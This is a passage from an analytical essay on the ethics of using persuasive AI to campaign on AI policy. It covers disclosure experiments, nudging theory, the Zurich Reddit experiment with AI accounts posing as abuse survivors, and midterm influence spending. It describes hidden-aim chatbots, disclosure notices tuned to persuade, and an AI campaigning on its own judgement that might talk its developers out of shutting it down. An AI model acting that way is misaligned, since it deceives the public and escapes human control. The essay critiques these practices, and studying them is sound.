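The wording of the researchers' disclosure may also explain part of the drop. Their card told people that the chatbot was hiding its aim from them, which was true but damning. An honest campaign would not instruct its chatbot to hide its aim, so its notice might reduce persuasion by less. Nobody has tested a notice like the one proposed earlier, in which the rescue campaign admits to choosing the most persuasive reply but hides nothing.

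The wording of a disclosure can also strengthen the influence it discloses. In one of the nudge trials, the disclosure told participants that by going along with the default they would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives", which is more like a plea than a warning. An operator could draft fifty honest-sounding notices, test them all, and keep the one that produced the most agreement. Its campaign would then survive disclosure because the disclosure had become part of the persuasion. The test therefore means little unless someone other than the operator writes the notice.

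An influence can survive disclosure and still be objectionable. The love potion example suggests that an influence nobody could resist would survive any disclosure. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot kept talking down the other books after the warning, and this worked nearly as well as before.

The size of an effect also doesn't show how much manipulation went into it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice on matters such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making users depend on it or helping them. The researchers scored the conversations using existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. The methods may be poor detectors, but if they work, a conversation can contain a lot of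 manipulation and change people's beliefs very little.

### The 6.3 points that remain

Half of the measured shift remained after a very blunt warning. This is good news for anyone who wants to run an open campaign, since it suggests that AI persuasion doesn't depend entirely on secrecy. It also counts against the view that people will refuse to listen if they know a machine is trying to persuade them.

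Some of the 6.3 points may not be persuasion. Every group in the experiment talked to a chatbot that was arguing for a policy, so there is no baseline for how much people's answers would have changed after a neutral chat. The comparison between groups doesn't need that baseline, but the size of the remaining effect is less certain without it. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was supposed to raise their support may also have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

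The figure also includes the roughly one-fifth of the third group who did not correctly remember the warning. In an exploratory analysis that allows for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those it reached. That would leave a persuasive effect of perhaps four or five points among people who knew what the chatbot was doing.

Influence that survives disclosure does not necessarily come from good reasons. A warning about the chatbot's aim advises caution, but it doesn't identify which of the chatbot's seven facts are wrong or what the chatbot left out. Earlier participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims, and this experiment doesn't show that a warning helps. The researchers also measured attitudes right after the conversation. Most of the change Hackenburg and colleagues recorded had faded within months, and a disclosed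 effect could fade faster or more slowly than a hidden one.

A developer can still use the result in planning. Before starting a campaign, it could have an independent group show its notice to a sample of voters, measure the effect a month later, and treat that figure as what the campaign can achieve. If the figure is too small to bring about a halt, but the campaign would succeed without the notice, then its success depends on voters not knowing what the chatbot is for, which the publicity principle rules out.

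## Asking who controls the persuader

The fifth test is about who controls the persuader, and whether the people it tries to persuade can check or contest that control. A developer might show people an honest notice, find that its system still persuades them, and run its campaign openly, but it alone would still be deciding what millions of people heard about AI policy. Defenders of nudging reply that somebody or something always shapes people's choices, so there is no point in objecting when an institution does it.

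### What nobody can avoid

Sunstein (2024) supports this answer with everyday examples. Every shop displays some products first, and every menu lists its dishes in some order. Television viewers tend to favour channels with very low numbers over those in the hundreds, although switching takes almost no effort. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, concludes that it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such, since even the weather nudges us. But he thinks a government still has to justify the nudges it uses, and that sometimes it won't be able to.

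The argument does cover an AI assistant that answers questions. If a user asks whether governments should regulate AI more strictly, the assistant has to put some consideration first and leave many others out, just as a cafeteria has to put some dish at the front of the line. Even a refusal may suggest that the question is improper. But a developer doesn't have to make its assistant bring up the subject, argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, or learn from experience which replies change people's minds.

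Nor does the argument say which way an unavoidable influence should push. Nobody wanted the cafeteria director to arrange the food at random, because almost everyone agrees that fruit is better for people than dessert. People don't agree like that about AI policy, so chance is a more attractive option there. An assistant could toss a coin to decide which side of the debate to present first, and the effects of the order would roughly cancel out across its users. (The coin wouldn't help with the harder problem of which facts to include.)

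Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks the unavoidability argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that make a significant difference, and many choices come out about the same under a large number of equivalent wordings. He also objects that Sunstein uses the word "architecture" so broadly that it covers even a romantic moon. Many old cities grew up without a planner, and calling their layout urban planning would be like calling the uncharted Amazon a garden and concluding that gardening is inevitable.

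This is a good reply to anyone who treats the argument as permission to steer people. It helps less with an AI assistant, because a company designed it and every answer depends on training that somebody chose. Deliberate design is unavoidable in that case, which makes it more important to know who the designer is.

A rescuer could also say that keeping quiet is a choice, and that the developer would be responsible for a catastrophe it might have prevented by persuading people. Sunstein is somewhat sympathetic to this argument, because he doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act makes sense. Koralus answers that any government that isn't totalitarian has to draw the distinction, because there are many things it has no right to stop. A company has no more right than a government to correct every mistaken opinion it could.

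### Alien control

Hausman and Welch thought that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another in a way that accidental shaping does not. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) develops this into an objection about power. One party holds alien control over a person if it has the power to influence her life and she does not control that power. A gust of wind may change what she does without imposing anyone's will on her.

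The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, holds that a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if the other person never uses it. Interference that a person controls does not make them unfree. In Pettit's example, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet and can have it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner keeps the cabinet locked, but only on terms set by the person who gave them the key.

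On this view, a developer can't defend itself by its good intentions. Suppose a company could change the public's mind whenever it liked and would do so only for excellent reasons. The public would still depend on the company's goodwill. Schmidt says the worry remains even when the will imposed on people happens to match their own.

Schmidt accepts that alien control is bad but denies that nudging has to involve it. Critics say nudges are too hard to see for anyone to control. In reply, Schmidt compares nudges with ordinary regulation. Few European shoppers know how subsidies and tariffs affect which vegetables they can buy, but they could find out, and most nudges are easier to understand than the EU's farm policy. He admits that framing may be harder to spot than other nudges. The comparison is therefore less reassuring for AI persuasion, which depends so much on framing through what the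 system emphasises and leaves out.

Schmidt's case for public nudging rests on these conditions:

- A watchful person can detect each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, after it begins as well as before.
- Officials defend the policy in public, with reasons that are relevant to every adult citizen.
- Citizens have an equal share of influence over the policy, and can push it in a direction they prefer.
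- Courts, regulators and public interest groups can challenge it.

Consent at the outset is not enough to give someone control. If the person with the sweet tooth could never get the key back, they would have agreed to the arrangement but lost control of it. But people don't have to exercise their control all the time. A rider who leaves the reins slack while the horse goes where she wants is still in control, because she would pull on them if it turned.

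Persuasion can disable this kind of control. The rider pulls the reins only if the horse leaves the route she prefers, so she would never pull them if the horse could change her preference. When a government moves fruit to the front of a cafeteria, this doesn't change voters' opinions of the government, and they can vote against it if they dislike the scheme. But a campaign on AI policy changes the opinions that voters would use to judge it. Schmidt's conditions therefore need an addition. Either at least some of the people who can stop the campaign must be people it isn't trying to persuade, or those who can stop it must set its limits before it begins.

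### A developer, a government and an AI on its own

Schmidt did not write about AI campaigns, so the table applies his conditions to three possible persuaders by inference.

| Condition | Private developer | Elected government | AI acting on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can detect the influence and its purpose | Possible, if it publishes instructions and conversations | Possible, on the same terms | Doubtful, since nobody may know its purpose |
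| Someone defends it publicly | Yes, if willing | Yes | It could, but nobody could hold it to its answers |
| Citizens share influence over it equally | No | Yes, unless the campaign manipulates them | No |
| Others can challenge it | Only through outside law | Yes, if courts and opponents stay independent | Only while someone can switch it off |

A developer's main difficulty is that voters have no say in how it is run. Its directors answer to investors, and many of the people its system talks to live in countries whose governments have little power over it. Schmidt thinks nudges are easier to control when a school or a hospital adopts them locally, because students and patients have representatives there. A single model that serves the whole world is almost the opposite of this local arrangement. The developer could voluntarily give up some control, for example by letting an independent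 board that includes opponents of a halt stop the campaign at any time. This would constrain the developer only if it couldn't dismiss the board.

A government is more accountable, since voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. These checks work less well when the government is trying to change voters' political opinions, although Schmidt expects a healthy democracy to filter out nudges that serve partisan goals. bidt, a German institute that studies digital transformation, notes that governments usually need private companies for nudging based on large amounts of data, and expects this to shift power further away from individuals. A ministry that wanted a persuasive AI would probably have to get it from a developer, whose training choices it could not fully inspect.

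An AI that decided by itself to prevent a catastrophe would most clearly fail the test of who controls the persuader, however wise it was. Its developers might still be able to switch it off, but the public would not, and the developers would have that control only as long as the system didn't talk them out of using it. An AI that proposed a campaign, waited for permission and accepted a refusal would be much less worrying, because whoever gave permission would be making the decision.

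### From speed humps to chatbots

The worry about control predates chatbots. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017), a paper on how companies use large collections of personal data, compares two ways of influencing drivers without forcing them to do anything. A speed hump is fixed and slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from her new position and the current traffic.

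Yeung calls the second kind of influence a hypernudge. It uses feedback in three ways. The system adjusts what a person sees in response to what she does. It sends data about her to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. It also changes what she sees based on what it has learned from other people. A chatbot whose operator trains it on thousands of conversations to find the most persuasive replies fits this description well.

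Her other concern is scale. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, but a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people. Facebook once altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts would affect their own. It said they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Critics replied that nobody signing up could have expected such an experiment.

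Yeung describes hypernudges as extremely powerful, largely because they are personal and constantly updated. Later measurements support only part of this. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots personal information about their listeners, persuasion rose by less than half an attitude point on average. Her point about scale has held up better, since it doesn't depend on finding each person's hidden weaknesses.

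Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if a cafeteria rearranged its food for every person who walked in. Websites and apps already do something like this, and he calls them adaptive choice architectures. He thinks people overlook the influence because they stop noticing tools they are used to, just as someone hammering a nail looks at the nail and not the hammer.

In one of his examples, the taxi app Uber used to show drivers a coloured map of where demand was high, along with the exact extra pay on offer. In October 2015 it removed the figures and kept the colours, so drivers went on travelling to the red areas without knowing what they would earn. Uber was using a habit that its earlier design had taught them. An AI developer could use trust in the same way. After years of honest answers about recipes and tax forms, users would have good reason to believe its assistant,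 and the company could exploit that belief in the month before a vote on AI. The republican complaint about unused power then seems less abstract, because users depend on the company's restraint throughout those years.

Susser expects designers' interests to conflict with users', and he points out that large teams build these systems, so perhaps no single person feels responsible for their effects. He wants companies to be entirely open about why and how they influence users. He also wants designs that occasionally interrupt users to show them how the system is steering them, and a legal duty to create systems that advance users' interests "beyond any doubt". A rescue campaign would struggle to meet that last requirement, since the campaign asks some people to accept a loss for the sake of others.

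### Replacing the persuader with a tutor

Koralus also worries that nudging by AI may stop people from learning. Science and markets correct their mistakes because many people try different things and respond to what happens. A nudge depends on somebody's picture of how the world works. If people make most of their decisions through a system with one picture built in, they have fewer chances to find out if it is wrong. Even a pension default could become a mistake if the economy changed and employees had got out of the habit of thinking about their savings.

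Koralus adds that if everyone receives different nudges, they may share only a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest".

His alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions about a subject but does not try to win her over. The student may not even know what her tutor thinks. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means to do with questions), in which a person's judgement would stay the same if she considered a suitable range of further questions. For example, someone ordering dinner in a hurry might normally choose fish and vegetables. A banner showing what is popular nearby could make him worry about missing out and order something else, which he would regret if he thought about it. The banner would prompt him to consider a question without helping him reach a stable judgement.

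A tutor of this kind might ask a voter what would happen if other countries ignored a halt, what patients would lose, and how anyone could tell that a system was safe. It would have to leave her free to think it through and still oppose the halt. The rescue campaign is incompatible with that freedom, so Koralus's proposal replaces the campaign instead of improving it. A developer who was sure that the arguments favoured a halt could still choose the tutor and trust that enough voters would agree.

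Someone has to choose the questions, and this is the weak point. Koralus admits that the tutor's own opinions guide the choice, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. Asking twenty questions about extinction and none about medicine would be covert campaigning. He therefore wants control decentralised. Users would own their systems, keep their conversations private, select sets of questions developed by communities they trust, and choose between competing agents in a market. This would spread control much more widely than any notice or audit could. But users might choose communities that already agree with them. Their systems would probably also still rely on a few large models, and Koralus recognises that models trained on the same data may share weaknesses.

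### The arithmetic of concentration

We can quantify the benefit of spreading influence out. Suppose *n* advisers, such as newspapers, friends and chatbots, each reach an equal share of the electorate and move their listeners by 3 attitude points. Each adviser independently pushes for or against a halt with equal probability. The electorate's average opinion then moves by the average of these pushes, most of which cancel out.

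The variance of a single push is 3 squared, or 9. Averaging *n* independent pushes divides the variance by *n*, so the typical net shift (the standard deviation) is 3 divided by the square root of *n*. The second column of the table gives the results for independent pushes, and the third gives them for advisers who tend to lean the same way, with a correlation of 0.25 between any two of them.

| Number of advisers | Typical net shift if independent | Typical net shift if correlated |
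|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.5 |

The net shift almost disappears with independent advisers, but it never falls below 1.5 points with correlated ones, however many there are, because they all share part of the same lean. Having many chatbots may therefore offer less protection than it seems to, particularly since Hewitt and colleagues found that six different models moved opinion in similar ways. The size of each adviser's audience also matters. If one assistant advised half the electorate and 10,000 independent advisers shared the rest, the typical shift would again be about 1.5 points.

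The calculation treats every push as noise, which isn't always fair. If a halt really is a good idea, honest advisers will tend to favour it for the same reasons, and that shared push shouldn't cancel out. Advisers also make mistakes, but when many advisers make different ones, the mistakes cancel out and what they are right about remains. If one model advises everyone, its mistakes don't cancel out, and fewer people have heard different advice and might notice them.

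Leading assistants are already large enough for this to matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users in the middle of this year. If 1 percent of a billion users discussed AI policy with it once in a month, that would be 10 million conversations. A human canvasser who had 20 conversations a day, 250 days a year, would have 5,000 a year, so 2,000 canvassers would need a whole year to match that month. The canvassers would also disagree with each other, and some would refuse to deliver a message they thought was wrong or would tell a journalist about their instructions. A company that changes its model's instructions needs far fewer people to cooperate.

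People could lose other independent sources too. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, quote Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who expects a language model to stand in front of almost every application and database. They also cite a warning that widely used models could spread "one implicit perspective" across many areas of life. A voter who reads three newspapers through the same assistant's summaries has fewer than three independent sources.

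### The developer's own stake

A pension provider that sets its customers' default option has a conflict of interest. An AI developer that campaigns on AI policy has a similar one, because the law in question will determine what it may build and sell. Some AI companies already spend money on elections. A persuasive assistant would give them another way to influence the people who regulate them, at little extra cost.

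It isn't obvious which way a developer's conflict of interest would bias it. A developer that calls for a halt might be sincere, since it would lose its future products. But a halt could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began, and expensive safety rules could keep smaller rivals out. It helps to check whether the law the company wants would bind it at least as tightly as its competitors. This check matters especially for Karnofsky's imagined company, Magma, whose main purpose is to keep other developers from causing a catastrophe.

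The company's interests can affect the campaign even if nobody there lies. Staff who believe the world is safer with their company in the lead will find arguments for that view convincing, and may train the system to favor those arguments too. Yeung cites legal scholars who make a related point about search engines, which rank pages by criteria that also serve the search company.

Yeung also discusses what the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls digital gerrymandering, in which a social network uses its data to influence how people vote. She imagines Facebook telling users that it designs their News Feeds to help its business, and thinks this would be far too vague to excuse the practice. If Facebook instead told users that their feeds favour the candidates it prefers, those who stayed might have consented to the bias, but most people never read such notices. Yeung mentions an estimate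 that reading every privacy policy one accepts online would take 244 hours a year.

Automated lobbying makes the conflict more direct. Chaudhary and Penn describe a demonstration by the researcher John Nay in which a language model searched US congressional bills for any that affected a given company, then drafted persuasive letters asking the bills' sponsors to change them. An AI developer could use such a system on every AI bill in the world, and a legislator who received one of the letters might ask that developer's assistant to summarise it.

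### Whether competition and regulation can supply the check

Defenders of private persuasion can say that users are free to switch to another assistant. The market for assistants is competitive. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* describes Google's assistant gaining ground on OpenAI's, so a company that annoyed its users with propaganda would risk losing them.

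Schmidt gives three reasons to doubt that customers can control companies' nudges by leaving. A company that loses a customer rarely learns why. Customers can't punish an influence they haven't noticed. And a nudge that works brings in more business, so the market rewards it. The third reason applies less directly to opinions about AI law, which don't make anyone buy more. But the first two apply strongly, because people choose an assistant for help with work or homework and are unlikely to switch over a slant they can't see.

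Competition also corrects some biases better than others. If a developer campaigned to halt its rivals' work, the rivals would have strong reason to respond, and they have persuasive systems of their own. They would have much less reason to correct a slant that benefited the whole industry, such as playing down the case for strict liability. Even when companies push in opposite directions, each voter may use only one company's assistant. Average opinion might then stay the same while two groups of users moved further apart.

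Regulation looks more promising. Schmidt argues that anyone who fears alien control should want democratic governments to limit private nudging, and describes four ways they can. A government can replace a company's nudge with its own, such as by putting health warnings on cigarette packets in place of the maker's design. It can set rules, such as requiring stricter default privacy settings. It can nudge back, such as by adding traffic-light labels to food. It can also threaten regulation, which is sometimes enough to change companies' behavior.

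Few people would want a government to write an assistant's answers about politics, so the first method is a poor fit. Rules are a better fit. A legislature could forbid developers from using their general-purpose assistants to promote their own policy positions, and let an independent regulator check compliance by inspecting the assistants' instructions and training goals. It could also pay for an assistant run by a public body at arm's length from ministers, though that would need its own safeguards.

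A developer can try to persuade the people who would write these rules. Tobacco companies also lobby against packaging laws, but an AI developer has a product that people may ask how to vote. The rules would therefore have to be in force before the AI became very persuasive, which is difficult because legislatures are usually slow.

Judges who own shares in a company are expected to step aside from its cases, even if they believe they can be fair. A developer could voluntarily adopt a similar rule for AI policy, and have its assistant explain the arguments when users ask but never campaign on the subject. The developer could still argue for a halt under its own name, through people whom journalists and legislators can question.

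## Applying the tests to campaigns on AI policy

Nobody has openly used a persuasive AI to win support for halting AI development, so anyone judging such a campaign has to reason from similar cases. In an experiment on Reddit, AI accounts argued with people who thought they were talking to humans, but about contested topics in general rather than AI policy. In the 2026 US midterm elections, rival groups spent heavily to influence AI policy, but people did almost all the persuading. A rescue campaign could use the Reddit experiment's methods to influence AI policy.

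### Hidden accounts on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has 3.8 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view shifts can award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. The rules ban undisclosed AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted there through AI-run accounts and told nobody until they had finished.

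According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, had a language model judge them against each other, and published the winner after a random delay. In one version, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In another, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had already won deltas.

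Some of the accounts claimed to be people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being raped as a 15-year-old boy, one that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

It is unclear how persuasive the accounts were. According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about eight per hundred comments. But Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that the researchers didn't control for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system. A delta also doesn't show that someone still held the new view a week later.

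The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary. In a statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject's "high societal importance" made the study crucial. They argued that people who have agreed to take part in an experiment don't behave like people who are unaware that anyone is trying to persuade them, and that real bad actors would not ask for consent. They added that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful, and that an ethics committee had approved their approach.

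The university's account of that approval is less favourable to the researchers. In The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), a spokeswoman says the committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, though its advice was not binding. Search Engine Journal reports that the moderators alleged the researchers had told the committee they would use arguments based on values, then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

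Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Some readers of Retraction Watch thought the research question was important enough to justify the deception. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, said he felt violated but believed the researchers meant well.

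### What the agents did, and how the tests apply

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments from an archive the moderators released. The AI claimed an identity of its own in 43 percent and referred to the identity of the person it was answering, or of some wider group, in 46 percent. It disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93 percent and conceded something in 73 percent. It cited outside sources in 75 percent and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent. Earlier studies found that most human counterarguments on the forum make no claim to authority.

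Many comments also encouraged mental shortcuts. In 44 percent, the AI used a vivid case as evidence of how common something was, and in 41 percent it judged how likely something was by how well it fitted a familiar type. Another language model did the labelling, so these figures need some caution, though two people checked a sample of the bias labels and mostly agreed with them. The human figures come from different discussions, and the analysis doesn't link any tactic to success in changing minds.

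The experiment does better on some of the five tests than the outcry might suggest. People who post on r/changemyview have asked for opposing arguments, which is a point in the experiment's favour on the own-judgement standard. They could ignore a comment, and other people were replying in the same thread, so they had more protection than in a private chat. Many of the comments also contained real arguments.

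But invented testimony is a falsehood, whatever argument comes with it. If a survivor of abuse says that a policy would have harmed him, his experience is some evidence about the policy, but only if he exists. People who replied to him could not correct for this, because the forum's rules gave them reason to believe he was real. They had asked other people for counterarguments, under a rule against hidden AI, so their request doesn't amount to consent. The researchers had read the comments before posting them, which shows that human review doesn't protect people if the reviewer approves of the deception.

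The experiment fails the tests of disclosure and control outright. The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked, though they had worked with other researchers who approached them beforehand. In a comment on Retraction Watch's report, a reader recalled the ethicist Sissela Bok's view that a society can consent to a type of secret, such as war plans, without being told each one. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept a period of undisclosed testing. The reader expected the forum to say no but thought the researchers should have asked anyway.

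Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough and that auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. A label would have discredited the false testimony, since nobody would believe that a chatbot had worked in a shelter. It would have helped readers much less with the outside sources, which they would still have had to check for themselves.

### The midterms: what happened and what critics allege

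The midterm campaigns were mostly about which candidates would write AI law. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that one network, Leading the Future, launched with backing from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI.

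A rival network, Public First, wants stricter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be used on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other money for elections. Both companies say they are independent of the networks.

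According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of persuasion because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to candidates who lost.

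Both networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertising, as the Los Angeles Times reported in June. An ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the Anthropic-backed network supported, quoted Donald Trump's praise of her. The super PACs' names, such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC, also don't indicate which industry backs them.

The main exception was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to be open about their safety procedures and report incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost. Ads against him brought up the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. An ad in his favour named the RAISE Act and said why he wrote it, so voters could at least see what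 the ad's sponsor cared about.

Both camps also used social media creators, though the evidence is better for some campaigns than for others. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays WIRED's reporting on Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future. The nonprofit reportedly paid influencers to praise American AI in posts about family life or personal productivity, and later to warn about China. Some posts carried an advertising label, but it was often unclear who was paying.

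Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* claims that more than 80 influencers on X were "likely" paid to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, and that most of them didn't disclose it. It bases this on a pattern of tracking links that leads to a marketing firm, Urban Legend, which declined to comment. The links are good evidence that the firm organised the posts, but much weaker evidence of who paid the firm. Some of the articles attacked OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and three took a cautious view of AI, so the posts don't look like work for a single client.

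In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston allege that Leading the Future is linked to anonymous accounts that mock its opponents. They point out that one account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers and turned to AI around the time that group began campaigning. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove who ran the account.

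Groups that warn about AI catastrophe pay creators too. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the British nonprofit ControlAI says it sponsored videos, including an episode of the science channel SciShow that received 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute says it has funded 30 media projects. Creators on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Inquirer calls the ControlAI videos paid or sponsored but doesn't say how prominently they named the sponsor.

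The table separates what is well established from what is not, and shows who did the persuading.

| Activity | Who was behind it | State of the evidence | Who did the persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election ads that seldom mentioned AI | Both super PAC networks | Documented | People |
| Paid posts praising American AI and warning about China | Build American AI | Reported by WIRED from people involved | People, some with suggested scripts |
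| Links to mostly pro-industry articles | Urban Legend, for clients it has not named | Inferred from tracking links | People, though some editorials on one of the sites seem to be AI-written |
| Accounts mocking AI's critics | Leading the Future, allegedly | Allegation | Not established |
| Paid videos warning about AI catastrophe | ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute | Confirmed by the groups | People |

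None of this reporting describes a chatbot arguing with voters about AI policy. Hidden sponsorship also occurs outside AI policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) describes candidates' own campaigns using it.

### Judging both sides of the midterms

Neither network did well on the test of reasons. An ad that says Trump praised a candidate gives voters a reason to support her, but that reason has nothing to do with why the sponsor paid for the ad. The creators made similar choices. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Both the new title and the ads linking Bores to Bankman-Fried had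 some basis in fact, but the campaigners picked those facts for their effect.

Each side also says it is serving the public, but each has something to gain. Leading the Future's donors would profit from lighter regulation. Public First's opponents say that strict rules would favour Anthropic, and early investors in Anthropic have been among the main donors to AI safety groups. These interests give voters a good reason to want to know who is paying for the campaigns, though they don't show that anyone is insincere.

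The law requires super PACs to report their donors, but the nonprofits associated with both networks can keep theirs secret. The Los Angeles Times traced $125 million on Leading the Future's side to Brockman, his wife and a venture capital firm. The Anthropic-linked side received $20 million from Anthropic and millions more from donors whose names are not public. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both OpenAI's and Anthropic's circles. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. An influencer who hides a sponsor fails the disclosure test, whichever policy the sponsor wants. A super PAC that reports its donors but runs ads under a bland name does better, though few voters will look up the filings.

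Opponents could contest these campaigns because anyone could watch the ads and answer them. After the race against Bores, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. A campaign run with AI needs fewer staff who could object, so it might escape that check. Voters' own views also gave them some protection. By election day, two thirds of them thought AI would do more harm than good, and in Florida the new governor publicly supported state AI rules even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him.

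### A campaign for a halt in four versions

Suppose a developer has an AI system that it trusts, and wants governments to halt unsafe AI development. It could use the system in any of these ways:

- **Open advocate.** The system argues for a halt, and tells people at the start who is paying, what it wants them to support and what its instructions are.
- **Assistant that answers when asked.** The developer's ordinary assistant discusses a halt only if the user brings it up. The developer hasn't trained it to favour one, but expects that a fair account of the evidence will persuade many people.
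- **Labelled chatbot with a hidden aim.** It says that it is an AI and offers to explain AI policy. Its instructions are to win support for a halt and not to admit this.
- **Hidden agents.** Thousands of accounts pose as worried parents, engineers and constituents, as the Zurich accounts posed as survivors and counsellors.

| Test | Open advocate | Assistant that answers when asked | Labelled chatbot with a hidden aim | Hidden agents |
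|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons or bias | Passes if its claims are accurate, since listeners know they are hearing one side | Passes if it covers both sides fairly | Fails, because listeners take a one-sided selection for a fair summary | Fails, because invented lives are false evidence |
| Own-judgement standard | Partly passes, since listeners can agree to hear it but a halt would bind others too | Mostly passes, because the user's own question sets the aim | Fails, because the operator chose the conclusion and hid it | Fails, because nobody agreed to hear from machines |
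| Resistibility | Passes if people have time to check what it tells them | Passes on the same condition, since the user starts and ends the discussion | Doubtful, since people can leave but have little reason to be on guard | Fails in practice, because people can't discount a crowd that they believe is real |
| Disclosure | Passes if outsiders can confirm the notice is true | Passes if the developer publishes its instructions and training aims | Fails, since it reveals only that it is an AI | Fails, since it hides even that |
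| Control | Fails unless people outside the company can stop it | Doubtful, because one company's slant could reach a very large audience | Fails, because nobody can contest an aim they don't know about | Fails, because people can't object to a campaign they can't see |

The open advocate comes closest to ordinary campaigning, and its main problem is who controls it. The same chatbot would raise much less concern if a small charity ran it, because rivals could easily match its reach. A leading developer running it would need an independent board with the power to stop it.

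The assistant does best overall, but it is barely a campaign. If the evidence persuades few people, the developer has to accept that. The developer would be tempted to adjust the training a little, perhaps by rewarding answers that mention extinction early. Users would see the same polite assistant, but it would now be a labelled chatbot with a hidden aim. A promise not to campaign is therefore worth little unless outsiders can inspect later training as well as the first version.

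The labelled chatbot never denies being an AI, which would satisfy many people's idea of honesty, but the label omits its aim and instructions, which listeners most need to know. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed both for such a chatbot, it lost about half its effect, which suggests that much of the effect depended on secrecy.

Hidden agents fail every test, even if they cite only true facts about AI risk. A reader who saw forty of them posing as worried engineers in a thread would conclude that engineers are worried. Engineers may well be worried, but the agents' posts are not evidence of it.

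### Persuading a legislator and persuading a voter

The choice among these four versions matters even more when the listener is a legislator. She chose a job where people try to persuade her, and she usually has staff who can check claims or invite the other side to respond. She may also have to give public reasons for her vote, which her opponents can attack, while a voter who changes his mind after talking to a chatbot doesn't have to explain himself to anyone.

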